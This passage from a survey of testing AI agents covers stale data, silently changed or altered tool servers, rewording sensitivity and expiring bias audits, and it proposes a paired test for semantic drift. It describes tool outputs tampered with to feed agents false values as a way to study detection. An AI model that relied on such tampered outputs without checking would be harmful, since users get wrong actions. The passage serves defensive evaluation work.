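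Automatic retries raised the Llama agent's result on timeouts from three of ten to ten of ten, but no remedy the researchers tried raised its result on stale data above four of ten. They wrote the stale-data scenarios themselves and injected one fault at a time, so the results show which faults are hard for these agents but not how common such faults are.

GardenBench has about 100 short tests whose questions and exact answers stay the same, so it can reveal a change in a model but not a change in a tool the model uses. A full run costs less than $50. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran it once a day from August 17 to 31, 2026, on models from seven companies. The three leaders, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, frequently swapped ranks, but with only one run per day, it is unclear how much of this came from changes to the models and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

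The MCP-Bench experiment ran each task with both the genuine and the altered servers, and this pairing makes even a small sample informative. When the team turned on ProbeID's check, six of the 16 tasks went from affected to unaffected and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a result this one-sided would occur about 3% of the time.

### Could the agent have known?

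An agent that acts on a false value may have ignored evidence against it or never seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in simulated airline and shop tasks. It used a fault only if an agent could find evidence against it through its normal tools before relying on the false information. It recorded when that evidence appeared in each of 1,191 runs, with five models including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

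In one type of fault, the airline's tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation again. The table covers the first run of each case.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 |
| After first using it | 27 | 27 |
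| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%), but they had already seen the evidence against it in only 17 of those runs. When agents saw the evidence in time, the failure rate was 30%. We cannot conclude that the evidence caused the whole difference, because the agents chose whether to look. GPT-5.6-luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not see it in any of its 30.

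The way a tool presents its results can affect whether agents look for evidence. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation in a paired comparison, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

Agents sometimes act on false data even when they can see evidence against it. In another type of fault, the return date of a trip was too early, and the same response contained the outbound flight that contradicted it. Agents used the false date in all 149 runs.

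A test of semantic drift also needs to distinguish an agent's errors from missing checks in the system around it. If `get_weather` switches to Fahrenheit and the agent has no release note, second service or earlier reading to compare, its failure shows that the system lacks a check. The failure is stronger evidence of a problem with the agent if a contradictory reading was already in its context.

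### Rewording and changed meaning

Models respond to rewording even when the meaning stays the same, so a change in an agent's actions after a tester changes a source does not necessarily show that the agent understood the change. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) measured this response to rewording with a program called BenchDrift. The program rewords a problem, for example by making it more polite or addressing it to a chef, and a second language model discards any version whose correct answer has changed. The paper uses "drift" to mean a switch between a right and a wrong answer, not a change in meaning.

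One study tested eight open-weight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of one set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 38.2% in every wording and 99.2% in at least one. Across all models and benchmarks, the share of problems solved in at least one wording exceeded the share solved in every wording by an average of 74.7 points.

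The gap is large partly because there are so many rewordings. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Some rewordings also removed content or added ambiguity, and Thakur and colleagues did not have people confirm that the correct answers stayed the same. Still, the results show why a comparison between an old source and a new one needs a control. Without one, an agent that reacts to any new wording could appear to detect changes in meaning.

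### A paired test with harmless rewrites

A test can include both kinds of change by giving an agent several versions of the same source. Suppose an agent warns drivers of ice when the temperature is below 0 °C. The real temperature is −5 °C (23 °F), and a second weather service is available in every version.

| Version of `get_weather` | Description | Reading | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
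| Original | "Get current weather information for a location" | −5 | Send the warning |
| Harmless rewrite | "Current weather for any city" | −5 | Send the warning, without reporting a change in meaning |
| Open redefinition | The original, plus "in Fahrenheit" | 23 | Convert the reading and send the warning |
| Silent change | The original | 23 | Compare with the second service, report the change and send the warning |

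The test could work as follows.

1. Choose tasks whose outcome depends on the source, and have a person determine the correct action for each version.
2. Include harmless changes to results as well as descriptions. In their tests of ProbeID, Chen and colleagues used an added field, reworded error messages, and whole numbers written as decimals with the fields in a different order.
3. Keep the model, instructions and other sources the same, and run each version several times, since agents vary even when nothing has changed.
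4. Record whether the agent saw evidence of the change, and whether it did so before acting.
5. Report three rates separately. Detection is the share of runs with a changed meaning in which the agent identifies the change before relying on the value. False alarms are the share of runs with the original or a harmless rewrite in which it reports a change in meaning. Wrong actions are the share of runs, for each version, in which it does the wrong thing.

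The rates have to be separate because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. As the experiments on altered results showed, an agent may question a value and use it anyway. It may also act correctly by luck. At 25 °C, for example, the Fahrenheit reading is 77, and neither number calls for an ice warning, so an agent that missed the switch in units would still act correctly. Unfinished tasks need their own count because an agent that refuses every task takes no wrong actions.

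As with MCPShield, false alarms matter more when real changes are rare. An agent might detect 80% of changes and raise a false alarm on 5% of other tasks. If 120 of 1,000 tasks involved a changed source, it would raise 96 correct alarms and 44 false ones. If only 10 did, it would raise 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

DriftBench also has harmless controls, but it tests programs that check skill files, not what agents do with a changed source. A paired test still measures only the changes its designers thought of. To estimate S, a developer also needs q, which must come from records of the sources the agent uses in deployment.

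### When a test result expires

A test result describes an agent and its sources on the day of the test, and the model itself may change afterwards. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, studied this problem in audits, formal checks that others rely on as evidence. In the audit, language models decided whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran it in September 2025 and twice more in the fall of 2026, with 248,400 calls in total.

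Within a year, providers had retired two of the four models in the first audit and withdrawn a third from the service that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias differed significantly. It still favored founders from elite universities, but the premium was about four-fifths as large as before. The replacements for the retired models also favored these founders, though the size and form of the preference differed.

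Facchini distinguishes two causes. In version drift, the provider changes how it delivers a model, for example through new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the name comes to refer to a different model, or the model disappears. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, while New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. In both cases where Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

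Facchini therefore recommends auditing a model again whenever it changes, instead of at fixed intervals, and wants every response to identify the exact version that produced it. The same rule would suit an agent's sources, which a developer could retest after each new tool release or policy. But an unannounced change would not trigger a test unless someone detected it, so the developer would still need a small set of probes that runs on a schedule.
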